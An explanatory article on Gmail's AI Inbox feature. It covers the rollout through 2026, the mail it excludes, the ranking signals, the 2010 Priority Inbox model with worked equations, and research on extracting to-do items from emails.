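# Gmail's AI Inbox and Google's plans for an email assistant that acts

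## What AI Inbox is and who has had access to it

AI Inbox is a view in Gmail, Google's email service, that shows a short list of tasks and summaries instead of messages. Gemini, Google's AI model, reads the incoming mail and writes the list. Google announced AI Inbox on 8 January 2026 and gave it first to a small group of testers. It then added the view to its paid AI subscriptions, and in October it began rolling it out widely to business customers. As of December 2026, AI Inbox still works only in the United States and in English.

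On the web, users open AI Inbox from Gmail's side panel, where it sits just above "Inbox", according to 9to5Google's *Gmail rolling out AI Inbox beta for AI Ultra subscribers*. The page opens with a greeting, a count and the time of the last refresh. The first section, "Suggested to-dos", lists things the user apparently needs to do. Each item gives the required action in bold, adds some detail and links to the relevant email. The next section is "Topics to catch up on", where Gemini summarizes less urgent news on a subject in bullet points, often drawing on several threads. Google's help page for the feature, *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, gives upcoming travel, restaurant reservations and purchase confirmations as examples.

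Google's first examples came from household life. Its January announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, lists a bill due tomorrow and a dentist reminder as items that should "rise to the top". The demonstration showed a dentist appointment to reschedule, a coach waiting for a reply, and a fee for a sports tournament, with a team's season and a family gathering among the topics. When Google brought the view to workplaces in October, it described the same two sections in office terms, with deliverables and deadlines as the to-dos and "key decisions and status changes" as the topics.

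Blake Barnes, the Google vice president in charge of Gmail as a product, told reporters in January that "the traditional inbox will remain available," according to Briefly's *Gmail debuts a personalized AI Inbox, AI Overviews in search, and more*, a digest of TechCrunch's report. Users can hide AI Inbox with a checkbox in Gmail's settings. The two views share one mailbox, so clicking "Mark all as read" on a topic in AI Inbox also marks the underlying emails as read in the traditional inbox.

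Google says on the help page that a new user's first to-dos and topics can take up to seven days to appear, and that the view may look empty to someone who has not sent or received mail recently.

### What Gemini does with an email

Gemini is Google's name for both a family of large language models and the assistant that runs on them. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Given an email and an instruction such as "list what the recipient has to do", it produces a continuation that fits both, one word or part of a word at a time. Its training text includes so many examples of people asking each other for things that it can usually recognize a request however the sender phrases it, so nobody has to write separate rules for emails from electricity companies and dentists.

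An ordinary inbox shows the sender's name, the subject line and the first few words of each message, while AI Inbox shows to-dos written by a language model. Suppose a power company sends an email with the subject "Your statement is ready" and puts the amount and due date in the fourth paragraph. The model can write "Pay the electricity bill by Friday", which is more useful than the subject line to someone in a hurry. But that sentence appears nowhere in the email, and it can be wrong in ways that a copied subject line cannot. The model might pick up the wrong date, or tell the user to pay a bill that a direct debit has already settled. The link beside each item is therefore important, because it lets the user check the to-do against the original message.

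### The problem Google says it is solving

Google presents AI Inbox as a response to the volume of email. In its January announcement, the company wrote that Gmail has 3 billion users and that the amount of email is "at an all-time high", though it gave no figure for that amount. Google argued that email has changed so much since Gmail launched in 2004 that managing the flow of information now matters as much as the messages themselves. AI Inbox is supposed to separate critical updates from those that are "just noise".

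Google called its remedy a "personal, proactive inbox assistant". Barnes used nearly the same words in an interview with Fortune two months later, and *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents them as Barnes's overarching vision for the product. "Personal" means that the ranking differs from user to user. Gmail tries to identify each person's "VIPs" from signals such as how often they exchange mail. "Proactive" means that the user does not have to ask. Barnes explained it to reporters as "showing you what you need to do and when you need to do it".

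On the same day, Google also announced AI Overviews, which summarize long threads and answer questions about the inbox, along with the drafting tool Help Me Write, one-click Suggested Replies and a style checker, Proofread. Nearly all of these work only after the user opens a thread, types a question or starts a draft, whereas AI Inbox prepares a list before the user has decided what to look for. This is more ambitious than summarizing a thread because the system has to judge which messages deserve attention, and a user who trusts the list may never see what it left out.

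"Assistant" was the least precise of the three words, because in January AI Inbox could only show users a task and the email it came from. Users had to do the task themselves. In May, Google added functions for acting on the to-dos.

### From trusted testers to paying customers

Google released the other January features immediately, some free to everyone and some to subscribers, but limited AI Inbox to "trusted testers", its term for a limited group who get a product before its wider release. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* uses the same term for Workspace Experiments, a program that offers early features to people with personal accounts. Google did not say in the announcement how it had picked the testers or how many there were; Android Authority, a technology site, put them at "a handful".

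Those testers had a fairly bare version. It worked only in the United States, in a browser and with consumer accounts, according to Briefly's *Google is taking over your Gmail inbox with AI*, a digest of The Verge's report. Testers could not tick off a finished task. Google told Android Authority that a "Mark as done" button would come soon, but declined to comment on phone apps.

AI Inbox first became available to paying customers on 31 March, when Google began a beta in the United States for subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. The plan then cost $249.99 a month and also included cloud storage and heavier use of Gemini, though Android Authority described AI Inbox as something Google "wants to sell to you". Google's plan page now lists Ultra from $99.99 a month, with a second tier at $199.99.

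AI Inbox came to phones in May, when Li, the editor-in-chief of 9to5Google, reported that it had appeared in the bottom bar of Gmail's mobile apps. That month's availability table in Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists AI Inbox on web, iOS and Android, with Ultra still the only plan that includes it.

On 19 May, Google opened the view to subscribers on its two cheaper plans, AI Plus and AI Pro, again only in the United States. Kim (2026) announced the change together with the new functions in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*. This mattered more than the March beta for anyone with a personal account, because every paid Google AI plan now included the feature. According to Android Authority's *Gmail's fancy AI Inbox is coming to more users* (2026), Google had not said whether the functions would differ between plans or when other regions would follow.

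Google followed a separate schedule for Workspace, its suite of office applications, where accounts are run by an employer, school or other organization. In February, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) promised business users "a number of" the January features, starting with customers in an early-access program called Gemini Alpha. By 19 May, Kim wrote, AI Inbox was in preview for customers on Enterprise Plus, one of the higher Workspace editions. It stayed in preview through the summer. In August, Google's plan comparison page listed AI Inbox under all three consumer subscriptions and left the Workspace columns blank.

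The wider business release came on 15 October. According to Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices, organizations that take new features early had begun to receive AI Inbox on 12 October, and those on the slower schedule followed from 26 October. Google allowed up to 15 days for each wave, so the rollout should have reached both groups by about 10 November. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reported that it covered the web and the phone apps.

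Google's notice is inconsistent about which organizations qualify. It lists Business Starter, Enterprise Starter and the AI Pro add-on for schools as eligible, along with the Standard and Plus editions and Frontline Plus. But in a note at the bottom, Google delays the Starter and Education editions to "the coming months". The safer reading is that the Standard and Plus editions and Frontline Plus got the feature in October, and that Google has only promised it to the others. Google also told administrators that there is "no admin control for this feature", so an employer cannot turn off AI Inbox separately, although it can do so with Gmail Live, the voice search that Google brought to Workspace on the same day.

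### Who can use it in December 2026

People with personal accounts need a paid plan (AI Plus, AI Pro or AI Ultra) to use AI Inbox. Free accounts in the United States get thread summaries, Help Me Write and Suggested Replies, but not AI Inbox. In the most recent expansion of Gemini in Gmail, on 10 November, Google (2026) extended thread summaries and a basic version of Help Me Write to all adult Workspace users, whatever their edition, but not AI Inbox. Releasebot's collection of Gmail notices, which runs to 20 November, lists no later expansion of access to AI Inbox.

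All users must also be 18 or over, live in the United States, have their language set to US English, and keep Gmail's "smart features" on, the setting that lets Google use message content for automated functions. The help page from June calls the product a beta that "may change over time".

Google has given no date for other countries or languages. In its general guidance on Gemini in Gmail, the company promises to expand gradually, in keeping with "local regulations and our AI principles", but this is too vague to indicate where or when. The rollout of a related feature is a better guide. In September Google opened AI Overviews in Gmail search, which answers questions about a user's mail, to paying customers around the world who use Gmail in English. It excluded personal accounts in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. If AI Inbox follows the same path,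 English-speaking subscribers in countries such as Canada or Australia will probably get it well before anyone with a personal account in Europe.

### What Google has disclosed about how it works

Google has named some of the signals AI Inbox uses to identify important senders and listed the kinds of mail it ignores. In January, Google told Android Authority that Gmail judges whether a user has dealt with a to-do by whether they have, for example, read, archived or deleted the email. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google says it does not train its AI models on personal Workspace content and calls the way it processes the mail "engineered privacy".

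Google has not published the design of AI Inbox. It has not said what instructions Gemini receives with each batch of mail, whether one model does all the work or several divide it, how much each ranking signal counts, or what makes an item drop off the list. It is also unclear which model the feature uses. 9to5Google reported in January that Gemini 3 powered it, while Google wrote that Gemini 3 made "many of these improvements" possible. Google has since released Gemini 4, and its October notice about AI Inbox does not name a model. The announcements also give no figure for how often a to-do is wrong or how often the list misses a real one.

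Some of the early statements are also out of date. In January, Google said that AI Inbox did not look into Calendar or other apps directly, so it would detect a meeting only if the invitation had arrived by email. By June, according to the help page, the link beside an item might open a "related email, chat, or another source". In October, Mehta wrote that the May updates let the feature draw on other Google apps, including Calendar.

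## Which messages it reads and how it ranks them

An email can be missing from AI Inbox because Google excludes that type of mail or because Gmail ranks it as less important to the user than other messages. Google has published a list of the excluded types, but it has said little about ranking beyond naming a few signals, so the best account of how such a system can work is still a paper that three Google engineers wrote in 2010.

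### What Google leaves out

Gmail automatically sorts incoming mail into categories such as Primary, Social and Promotions. AI Inbox's broadest exclusion is everything outside Primary, the only category it surfaces information from, according to Google's help page. This is a simple way to exclude most marketing. Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026), written by a reviewer with over 100,000 emails in their inboxes, ranks the absence of promotions among the feature's best qualities. But AI Inbox also inherits the mistakes of this older sorting system. If Gmail files a school newsletter under Promotions, a registration deadline in it won't reach the to-do list, even if Gemini would have recognized it.

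It's not entirely clear whether AI Inbox reads Updates, an optional tab where Gmail collects receipts, bills and statements. Google's rule excludes everything outside the Primary tab, but its help page gives only Social and Promotions as examples. If Updates is also excluded, AI Inbox could miss bills and purchase confirmations for users who have turned that tab on, though Google lists both among its examples of what AI Inbox is for. Users without the tab would get those messages in Primary, so two people with identical mail could see different lists.

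AI Inbox also excludes spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. It therefore depends on Gmail's spam filter to keep fraud out and let legitimate mail through. Excluding deleted mail loses little, since people have usually finished with an email they delete. Excluding archived mail, which leaves the inbox but stays in the account, may lose more. Many people archive an email when they have dealt with it, but others do it to tidy up while the task is still open. Muting a thread keeps later replies out of the inbox, so if someone mutes a long discussion of an office move, AI Inbox won't show them a later reply asking everyone to pack their desks by Friday.

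AI Inbox leaves out snoozed emails, which users have hidden until a chosen date. This avoids repeating a reminder they have already set, but people mostly snooze emails they intend to act on, so AI Inbox doesn't show everything they have to do. Google doesn't say whether a snoozed email becomes eligible once it returns to the inbox, though it presumably does.

AI Inbox doesn't support attachments, delegated inboxes or encrypted emails. The lack of support for attachments probably matters most to an ordinary user. For example, a landlord might write "Please find the renewal terms attached" and put the 15 December deadline for a reply in the attached PDF. If Gemini has only the body of the email, the best it can write is "Review the renewal terms", with no date. Invoices, contracts, school letters and medical forms often arrive this way, with the deadline only in the attachment.

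Delegation lets the owner of a Gmail account give other people permission to read and send its mail, but AI Inbox doesn't cover the accounts these delegates look after. In June, Google (2026) brought delegation to the Gmail phone apps, where delegates can now see their own mail and the delegated mail in one view. An account can have up to 1,000 delegates, with 40 using it at once, so delegation can serve a busy support desk as well as an executive's assistant. People in these jobs handle a lot of mail and would benefit a good deal from a short list.

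Google presumably uses "encrypted emails" to mean messages its systems cannot read, since most ordinary mail is also encrypted in transit between servers. Messages from a hospital or law firm that protects its mail this way will be missing from the list, although they are more likely than most to matter.

New users may also wait up to seven days for their first results, so a bill due in that time may never appear on the list. Google does not explain the delay. The system may need time to learn whom each user writes to, or the processing queue may be slow.

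All these rules cover what AI Inbox "surfaces", in Google's wording, but don't specify what Gemini reads. Gmail may remove the excluded mail before Gemini receives anything, or Gemini may process more of the mailbox and a later step may hide part of the result. Users can't tell which from the finished list.

### The archived conversations

One early test conflicts with the published filter. In *Google's AI Inbox could be a glimpse of Gmail's future*, Peters described trying the trusted-tester version in January on a personal account with six emails in the inbox. AI Inbox also brought up two archived conversations with Peters's wife, one about tax preparation and one about potty training their toddler. Neither was useful, because the couple already had a plan for the tax letter and were discussing the potty training in person.

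The later help page rules this out, so Google most likely changed the filter. Peters warned at the time that the early version might not represent the eventual release. The filter may also still let some archived mail through. Android Authority's June reviewer listed archived messages among the exclusions but didn't describe archiving any to check.

The stricter rule is clearly better for Peters, who archives an email as soon as there is a decision about it, but worse for people who archive everything on Friday afternoon and rely on search to find it again.

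### The signals Google has named

Google has named four signals that help Gmail identify whose mail matters. Its January announcement lists three: people the user emails frequently, people in their contacts, and relationships Gmail "can infer from message content". The fourth is which messages the user answers fastest, according to Peters's January report in The Verge.

How often someone writes identifies colleagues and close friends reasonably well. It doesn't help with a new doctor, whose first message may contain a test result, and it helps little with an aunt who writes twice a year, even if she is writing about a funeral. The contacts list partly makes up for this, because people tend to save their relatives' addresses. But the list also includes former landlords and plumbers hired once, and it rarely includes important senders such as the county court.

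Relationships inferred from the text are the most flexible of the four. An email signed "love, Grandma" identifies the sender as a grandmother even if the recipient hasn't saved her address, and "your appointment with Dr. Osei on Tuesday" can identify a new doctor. But this method depends on the sender making the relationship clear. It can also make a salesperson look like an acquaintance if they open with "great talking to you last week" after a conversation the recipient barely remembers.

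How quickly people reply to a message depends on how easy it is to answer as well as how important it is. They might answer a question about lunch within a minute but leave a mortgage form for a week. Bills and tickets usually need no reply, so Gmail has no reply time to measure for them.

A court notice scores low on all four measures. The recipient has never written to the court, saved its address or made a habit of answering it, and the formal text gives little sign of a personal relationship. Ignoring the notice could still do the recipient more harm than ignoring everything else that arrived that day.

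The bill and the dentist reminder in Google's announcement suggest that a message's due date and the request it contains also affect its ranking, since few people correspond regularly with their electricity company and appointment reminders often come from addresses that don't accept replies. Google mentions these examples almost directly after the VIP signals, as if those signals accounted for them, but doesn't explain how.

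Barnes also told The Verge that there is no limit on the number of to-dos. If so, AI Inbox must apply some kind of cut-off rather than fill a fixed number of places with the highest-ranked messages, so the list grows and shrinks with the mail. Android Authority's reviewer sometimes found the lists nearly bare and suspected that the feature "probably filters out too much". The reviewer also noticed that when both partners in the household received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted it for only one. A personal ranking would do this by design if, say, one partner always deals with the landlord. Different tab settings or variation in a language model's output between runs could also cause it.

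Users cannot set a rule to correct how AI Inbox selects or ranks messages. In January Barnes told Peters that people might eventually be able to tell it to watch for mail from a particular person, and in June Android Authority's reviewer was still asking for such a control. The help page describes buttons to remove a to-do or give positive or negative feedback, but Google doesn't say whether pressing them changes what that user sees later.

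### Priority Inbox, the ranker Google did publish

Google tried to rank mail by importance long before Gemini. *Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010) introduced Priority Inbox as an experimental response to the volume of email, the same problem Google cites now, and noted that Google's own staff received hundreds or even thousands of messages a day. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater), a short machine-learning workshop paper that Google Research's *Douglas Aberdeen* page dates to 2010, later described how the system worked. Google has not said that AI Inbox uses any part of this system, but the paper shows what a ranker built on users' behavior can do and where it goes wrong.

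Any such system first needs a definition of "important" that a computer can check. Asking users to label their mail would have been tedious, so Aberdeen and colleagues defined importance by what the user goes on to do. The system estimates the probability

$$p = \Pr\big(a \in A,\; t \in (T_{\min}, T_{\max}) \mid f, \text{seen}\big)$$

Here $a$ is the user's action on the message, and $A$ is the set of actions that count as signs of importance, such as opening it, replying to it or manually correcting its label. $t$ is the delay between delivery and action, and $f$ is the list of the message's features. "Seen" means the user has had an opportunity to see the message. Without that condition, mail that arrived during a two-week vacation would look unimportant.

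The lower end of the time window, $T_{\min}$, is under 24 hours and gives people time to react before the system draws a conclusion. The upper end, $T_{\max}$, is measured in days because Google had to store the features of every message while it waited. A user who habitually responds later than that generates no training data, and a response to the mortgage form after two weeks would also come too late to be counted.

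The system used many hundreds of features, which fall into four groups:

- Social features describe the dealings between sender and recipient, for instance the percentage of the sender's mail that the recipient reads.
- Content features pick out headers and recent terms that go along with the recipient acting, or not acting, on a message.
- Thread features record what the user has done in the conversation so far, such as starting it.
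- Label features use the labels that the user's own filters apply.

Each feature has a weight, and the system adds up the weights of the features that a message has. The engineers had plenty of data about Gmail users in general and very little about any one of them, so they gave each feature a shared weight $g_i$, which is the same for everybody, and a personal weight $w_i$, which records only how this user differs from the rest:

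$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n+k} f_i w_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The $n$ features in the first sum are common to all users, and the second sum can include $k$ more that exist only in the personal model. The formula on the right is the logistic function, which turns any score $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50%. A new user, whose personal weights are all zero, gets the shared ranking.

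This example uses two invented emails to the same person. In one, a colleague replies about lunch in a thread that the recipient started. The other is a first message from a court, with the subject "Notice of hearing". The weights below are also invented, and every feature listed has the value 1.

| Email | Feature | Shared weight | Personal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | Baseline for any email | −1.0 | 0.0 |
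| Lunch | Recipient reads most of this sender's mail | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Lunch | Recipient started the thread | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Court | Baseline for any email | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Court | No earlier mail from this sender | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Court | "Notice" in the subject | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The lunch email scores 1.1 from the shared weights and 0.6 from the personal ones, so $s = 1.7$ and the probability is about 85%. The court's email scores −1.3 and −0.5, so $s = -1.8$ and the probability is about 14%. The personal weight on "notice" is negative because this recipient's apartment building sends many notices that nobody reads.

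Now suppose the recipient does open the court's email within the window. The error $e$ is the outcome minus the prediction, 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, and the system adjusts each personal weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + f_i\,\frac{\operatorname{sgn}(e)\,\max(|e|-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\lVert f\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2C}}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes the system ignore small errors, and $C$ controls how much it adjusts its weights after larger ones. Aberdeen and colleagues set $C$ higher when a user had corrected a label by hand, since that is better evidence than a click, and higher still for new users' models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 0.5$, each of the three personal weights rises by about 0.19. If the shared weights don't change, an identical notice from another unknown sender would then score about 23%. But a person who gets one court notice in ten years gives the system too few examples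 for these updates to matter.

Whether a message counts as important also depends on the user's own threshold on $s$. With a threshold of 0, the lunch email is important and the court's email is not. Lowering the threshold to −2 would include the court's email, along with every other message that has a better than 12% chance of getting a response. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users varied hugely in how much "important" mail they wanted, and that their ordinary actions did not reveal this preference, partly because people open a lot of mail that is interesting but not important. The engineers therefore relied on manual corrections. When a user repeatedly marked messages as important, or repeatedly marked them as unimportant, the system immediately adjusted that user's threshold.

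Priority Inbox predicted importance with an accuracy of 80%, give or take 5 points, on a control group. Accuracy was 2 or 3 points higher among active users, which Aberdeen and colleagues attributed to presentation bias, meaning that the display itself influences which messages people open. The paper doesn't give the share of mail that was important, so it is hard to know how much better 80% is than guessing "unimportant" every time. The false negative rate was three to four times the false positive rate, so the system was much more likely to overlook a message that the user went on to act on than to promote one that the user ignored. Aberdeen and colleagues argued that many of these misses were correct from the user's point of view, because people read mail they admit is unimportant. That is plausible, but it also means that the 80% figure relies on a definition of importance that didn't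 quite match what they wanted to measure.

On a set of 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the shared model alone got 45% wrong. Adding personal weights reduced the error to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. Users mostly mark a message when the system has made a mistake, so these rates overstate how often it failed on ordinary mail, and the comparison between versions is more informative. The threshold, a single number per user, removed as many percentage points of error as the entire set of personal weights. How much mail a person wants to see apparently matters about as much as who it comes from, but the help page for AI Inbox describes no way to set that amount.

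Aberdeen and colleagues found that about 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail, than employees who received similar amounts of mail without it. The paper doesn't describe random assignment, so employees who already handled email quickly may have been more likely to try the feature, and a 6% saving is modest even if Priority Inbox caused all of it.

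### What a language model can add

Priority Inbox could detect the word "hearing" in a subject line and learn whether the recipient tended to act on such mail. It had no feature for the sentence in the body that gives the date after which the court may rule in the recipient's absence. A language model can pick out that sentence even in the first message from a sender, which is the main reason to expect AI Inbox to do better on messages like the court's.

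Android Authority's reviewer received an email from an apartment complex's online forum with the subject "A new post has been added to the wall". The reviewer got tens of similar emails each month and might well have ignored this one, but AI Inbox used the body of the message to bring up a warning about unauthorized parking. A ranker that relied on the subject line and past reading habits would probably have ranked that email low. This single example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often AI Inbox catches such messages.

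Relying on the text also has a weakness, because senders choose their words. A shop can put "final notice" above a discount code, but it can't fake a history of prompt replies from the customer, so it would make sense to use both kinds of evidence. Limits on computing are also a reason to combine methods. Aberdeen and colleagues chose a simple linear model so that they could serve millions of people, and they could update the models of 35 users per second on each processor core. Running a large language model over every incoming message takes far more computing, so Google has a reason to have a simpler model narrow down the messages first. It isn't known whether Google does this, or whether Gemini helps rank messages or only writes up those that another system has picked.

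AI Inbox also has a different aim from Priority Inbox, which predicted what users would do, so Gmail could check each prediction a few days later. Google describes AI Inbox as showing items that need the user's attention, which is a judgment about what users *should* do. If someone never opens the court's email, ranking it low was correct by Priority Inbox's definition but would be a serious failure for AI Inbox. Nothing in the mailbox records that failure, so clicks can't show whether AI Inbox ranked the email correctly. Barnes told Lichtenberg that Google relies heavily on "evals", sets of test cases, to check that generated text stays grounded in fact, but the interview includes no results. These tests can catch a to-do that misstates its email, but to find an email that the ranker wrongly left out, someone would have to go through the whole mailbox.

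Google also hasn't said whether AI Inbox uses its newer connections to other Google apps, such as the Calendar connection Mehta reported, to rank messages or only to fill in details. For example, a flight in tomorrow's calendar would be a good reason to move the airline's email to the top.

### How Apple Mail and Outlook choose

Apple discloses even less than Google about how it ranks messages, and Microsoft discloses much more. Apple Mail's Priority Messages puts time-sensitive emails at the top of the inbox. Apple gives a same-day dinner invitation and a boarding pass as examples but doesn't name any signals. Users add people to Mail's VIP list by hand, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, and Mail stars messages from those people. In Outlook, according to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, Copilot rates each new email high, normal or low, using factors such as the people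 on the thread, their job titles and the content, and it favors mail that requires action. The feature requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot license and excludes, among other things, meeting invitations, encrypted messages that Copilot can't read, and anything that a rule has moved out of the inbox. Before it starts, users have to write at least one instruction, such as "It's from my manager", and they can add others for topics or companies. Copilot then shows a few lines explaining why it considers a message important. An Outlook user could write an instruction like "It's from a court" before the hearing notice arrives, but Google's help page describes no way for AI Inbox users to do the same.

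## How an email becomes a to-do or a topic summary

After Gmail picks the messages that matter, Gemini turns them into lines such as "Pay the electricity bill by Friday". Google hasn't described how Gemini does this. The steps below are inferences from research on similar systems and from what the finished list has to contain, so AI Inbox may combine or reorder them.

A summary can be vague and still accurate. "The dentist wrote about your appointment" is true whether the dentist confirmed the appointment or cancelled it. A to-do has to specify an action, a person and usually a date, and one wrong detail can make it useless. *SkillEvolBench* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents turn experience into reusable skills, lists what a system should return for each task in an email thread: a description, the person responsible, the deadline and the source email.

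### From message to task

The first step is to find the sentence that creates a task, which may be a request, a promise or a deadline. Most sentences don't create one. In *ScopeIt*, Suryanarayanan, Patra and colleagues (2020) studied a Microsoft assistant that schedules meetings by email, and only about one sentence in seven in their test set was relevant to the meeting. They trained a model to pick out those sentences before the assistant did anything else. This improved precision (the share of the assistant's finds that were right) by 35% on average across six later steps, with no loss of recall (the share of the right answers that it found). A summary can still be useful if it misses a sentence, but a to-do often depends on a single one. A typical error is to treat a courtesy, such as "let me know if you have any questions", as a request.

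The system then has to decide whether the task falls to this user. A summary can report that somebody needs to book the hall, but the task should appear only on the to-do list of the person responsible. In a message to six people, the sender may ask one of them by first name, or ask nobody in particular. The usual mistake is to add one recipient's task to every recipient's list.

Research on meetings suggests that working out who has to do each task depends heavily on context. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a project of the transcription company Otter.ai, generated 570 hours of artificial meetings and tested whether AI systems assigned each action item to the right person. Given only the audio of one meeting, a set of OpenAI models got 49% right and a set of Gemini models 7%. Adding the models' own notes from earlier meetings barely helped. With slides, emails and samples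 of each speaker's voice as well, they reached 69% and 63%. Email is easier because every message carries its sender's name, so the system doesn't have to recognize voices.

To turn an email into a to-do, the system has to work out the due date, which a summary can leave to the reader. People write "by Friday", "end of next week" or "within ten days of this notice", and the system has to count from the day they wrote it. A common mistake is to read "tomorrow" in an email sent on Monday night as the day after the user opens the list. Time zones can matter too. In one of Suryanarayanan and colleagues' examples, the organizer mentions working from Dublin that week and having a colleague on Eastern time, and the assistant needs both facts to set the hour.

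The message alone may not show whether the task is still open. Unlike a summary, a to-do becomes outdated once the reader has acted on it. Later mail sometimes removes the need for the task, as when a colleague asks for a file in the morning and writes "never mind, found it" at noon. A system that reads only the first message will keep listing the request.

Several messages may concern one task, as when a school sends a form and two reminders for the same signature. The experimental Gmail assistant in *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) removes duplicates thread by thread, which handles replies but not reminders that start a new thread. To merge those, a system has to recognize the same task when it is worded differently. It also has to keep similar tasks separate. If it combined permission slips for two siblings into one to-do, a parent could overlook the second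 slip and that child could miss the trip.

The next step is writing the action line. Wilson's *Discover Gmail’s new AI features transforming your inbox* gives the example "send Ernie's vaccination records to Doggy Daycare". This line has to name the document, the dog and the recipient in a few words, and those details may come from different sentences or different emails. A summary has room for all of them, but writing a short line means choosing among them, which can easily cut the detail that makes the task doable and leave only "Send the records".

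Finally, the system attaches a link to the source email. When a to-do combines several emails, the latest is usually the best one to show, because an earlier one could give a deadline that the sender has since changed.

### Smart To-Do, an approach from before large language models

The system in *Smart To-Do* (Mukherjee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) wrote to-dos only for promises that the sender of an email had made, such as "I'll keep you posted". AI Inbox works on incoming mail, where the task more often belongs to the recipient.

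"Smart To-Do: Automatic Generation of To-Do Items from Emails" uses the Avocado collection, an anonymized set of 938,035 emails from the Outlook mailboxes of 279 employees. A classifier picked out sentences that looked like promises, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 84%. Annotators then saw each email with the promise highlighted, along with the previous message in the thread, and wrote a to-do. This produced 9,349 emails with two human-written to-dos each, typically about nine words long. A judge rated 100 of the to-dos on a four-point scale. They averaged 3.1 for fluency and 2.9 for completeness, so even annotators who were shown the promise often left something out.

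The first of the system's two stages selects sentences that help explain the promise. "I'll take a look at it" is useless until the reader knows what "it" is. The system builds an enriched query $\mathcal{E}$ from the promise, the subject line and the ten most frequent meaningful words, and scores every other sentence $s_i$ by

$$\Omega(s_i) = h(s_i)^{T} h(\mathcal{E})$$

where $h$ turns a piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The score is higher when the sentence and the query have more in common. With the best version of $h$, the top two sentences included at least one helpful one in 85% of emails, and the top three did in 92%. The previous message mattered a good deal. Of 100 emails that the researchers examined by hand, 44 were replies, and in 31 of those the message being answered contained a helpful sentence.

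In the second stage, a neural network reads the recipient, the subject, the promise and the selected sentences, and writes the to-do word by word. It can choose each word from its general vocabulary or copy it from the email. Copying lets it include names, dates and product numbers that may not be in its vocabulary.

Mukherjee and colleagues scored the system's to-dos by their overlap with a human-written one. On BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, the system scored 0.23, compared with 0.21 for one annotator against the other. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with gaps, the scores were 0.63 and 0.60. Stringing together the recipient, subject and promise scored 0.13 on BLEU-4 and 0.50 on ROUGE-L.

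The researchers described this as performance on par with humans, which is true of the wording, but word overlap is a poor measure of whether a to-do is right. In one of their examples, the promise was to look at "Bug 62", and the system wrote "Take a look at periodic and get back to Raymond". Nine of those ten words match the human version, but the to-do leaves out the bug number, the one detail Raymond's colleague needed. The test also used only emails that already contained a promise, so it didn't count the mistakes of the classifier, which at its measured recall misses about one promise in six.

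### Task extraction with language models in 2026

A large language model can find the task, gather the context and write the to-do in one step, an approach Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested as a future direction. Its output is rarely as garbled as "take a look at periodic". Recent work suggests that deciding what counts as a task is now the harder part.

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) tested this on 231 Italian and English emails from the researcher's inbox. Each system had to decide whether an email needed a reply, whether it called for a task within 48 hours, and whether it was noise that an assistant could ignore. The researcher's labels served as the right answers, and 68 emails needed a reply or a task. The table compares four of the systems: a simple statistical classifier trained on the researcher's labels, a model called Nimble that chooses among fixed answers, and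 two of Google's smaller downloadable language models.

| System | Emails needing action that it ignored (of 68) | Tasks it created | Needless tasks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical classifier | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Nimble v4-max | 8 | 33 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 26 | 21 |

The language models overlooked fewer important emails but created far more false tasks, and every system in the table found just 5 of the 20 real tasks. Part of the reason for the false tasks is that few emails need action. Wilson cites a Yahoo figure that the average person gets dozens of emails a day and acts on fewer than five. If someone gets 60 emails and five need action, a system that wrongly turns one in ten of the other 55 into tasks adds five or six false to-dos. About half the list is then wrong, even if the system catches every real task.

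Which system is better depends on how much worse it is to miss an email than to see a needless task. Lucca put this into a formula:

$$L = c\,m + t + 0.5\,d + n$$

Here $m$ is the number of emails needing action that the system ignored, $t$ the number of needless tasks, $d$ the number of needless draft replies and $n$ the number of noise emails left in the inbox. The user chooses $c$, the weight given to a missed email. The classifier's total is $12c + 9.5$ and Gemma 4 26B's is $3c + 69.5$, so the language model is the better choice for a user who considers a missed email worse than about seven needless tasks. With so few emails, though, the differences between the leading systems' totals were not statistically significant.

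Knowing the sender helped more than switching models. Gemma 4 26B identified the sender's relationship to the owner from the text of one email 60% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common relationship. For the 63% of emails where other mail from the same address had the owner's label, looking up that label gave the right answer 98.6% of the time. When Lucca added this lookup and a rule for automated server alerts, Gemma's recall on tasks rose from 25% to 65%. The rule would help less in an ordinary inbox, which has few server alerts, but the lookup resembles the VIP signals that Gmail already collects.

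People also disagree about what needs doing. Two outsiders labeled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's answers. Each marked 5 as needing a reply, while the owner had marked 18, and their agreement with the owner was barely above chance. A model that reads only the text faces the same difficulty, because it can't determine from the text how conscientious this user is about answering mail.

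These results probably understate what AI Inbox can do. Lucca's systems saw one message at a time, cut off at 1,500 characters, while Google can use larger models and more of the mailbox. The task figures are also based on 20 emails from one person.

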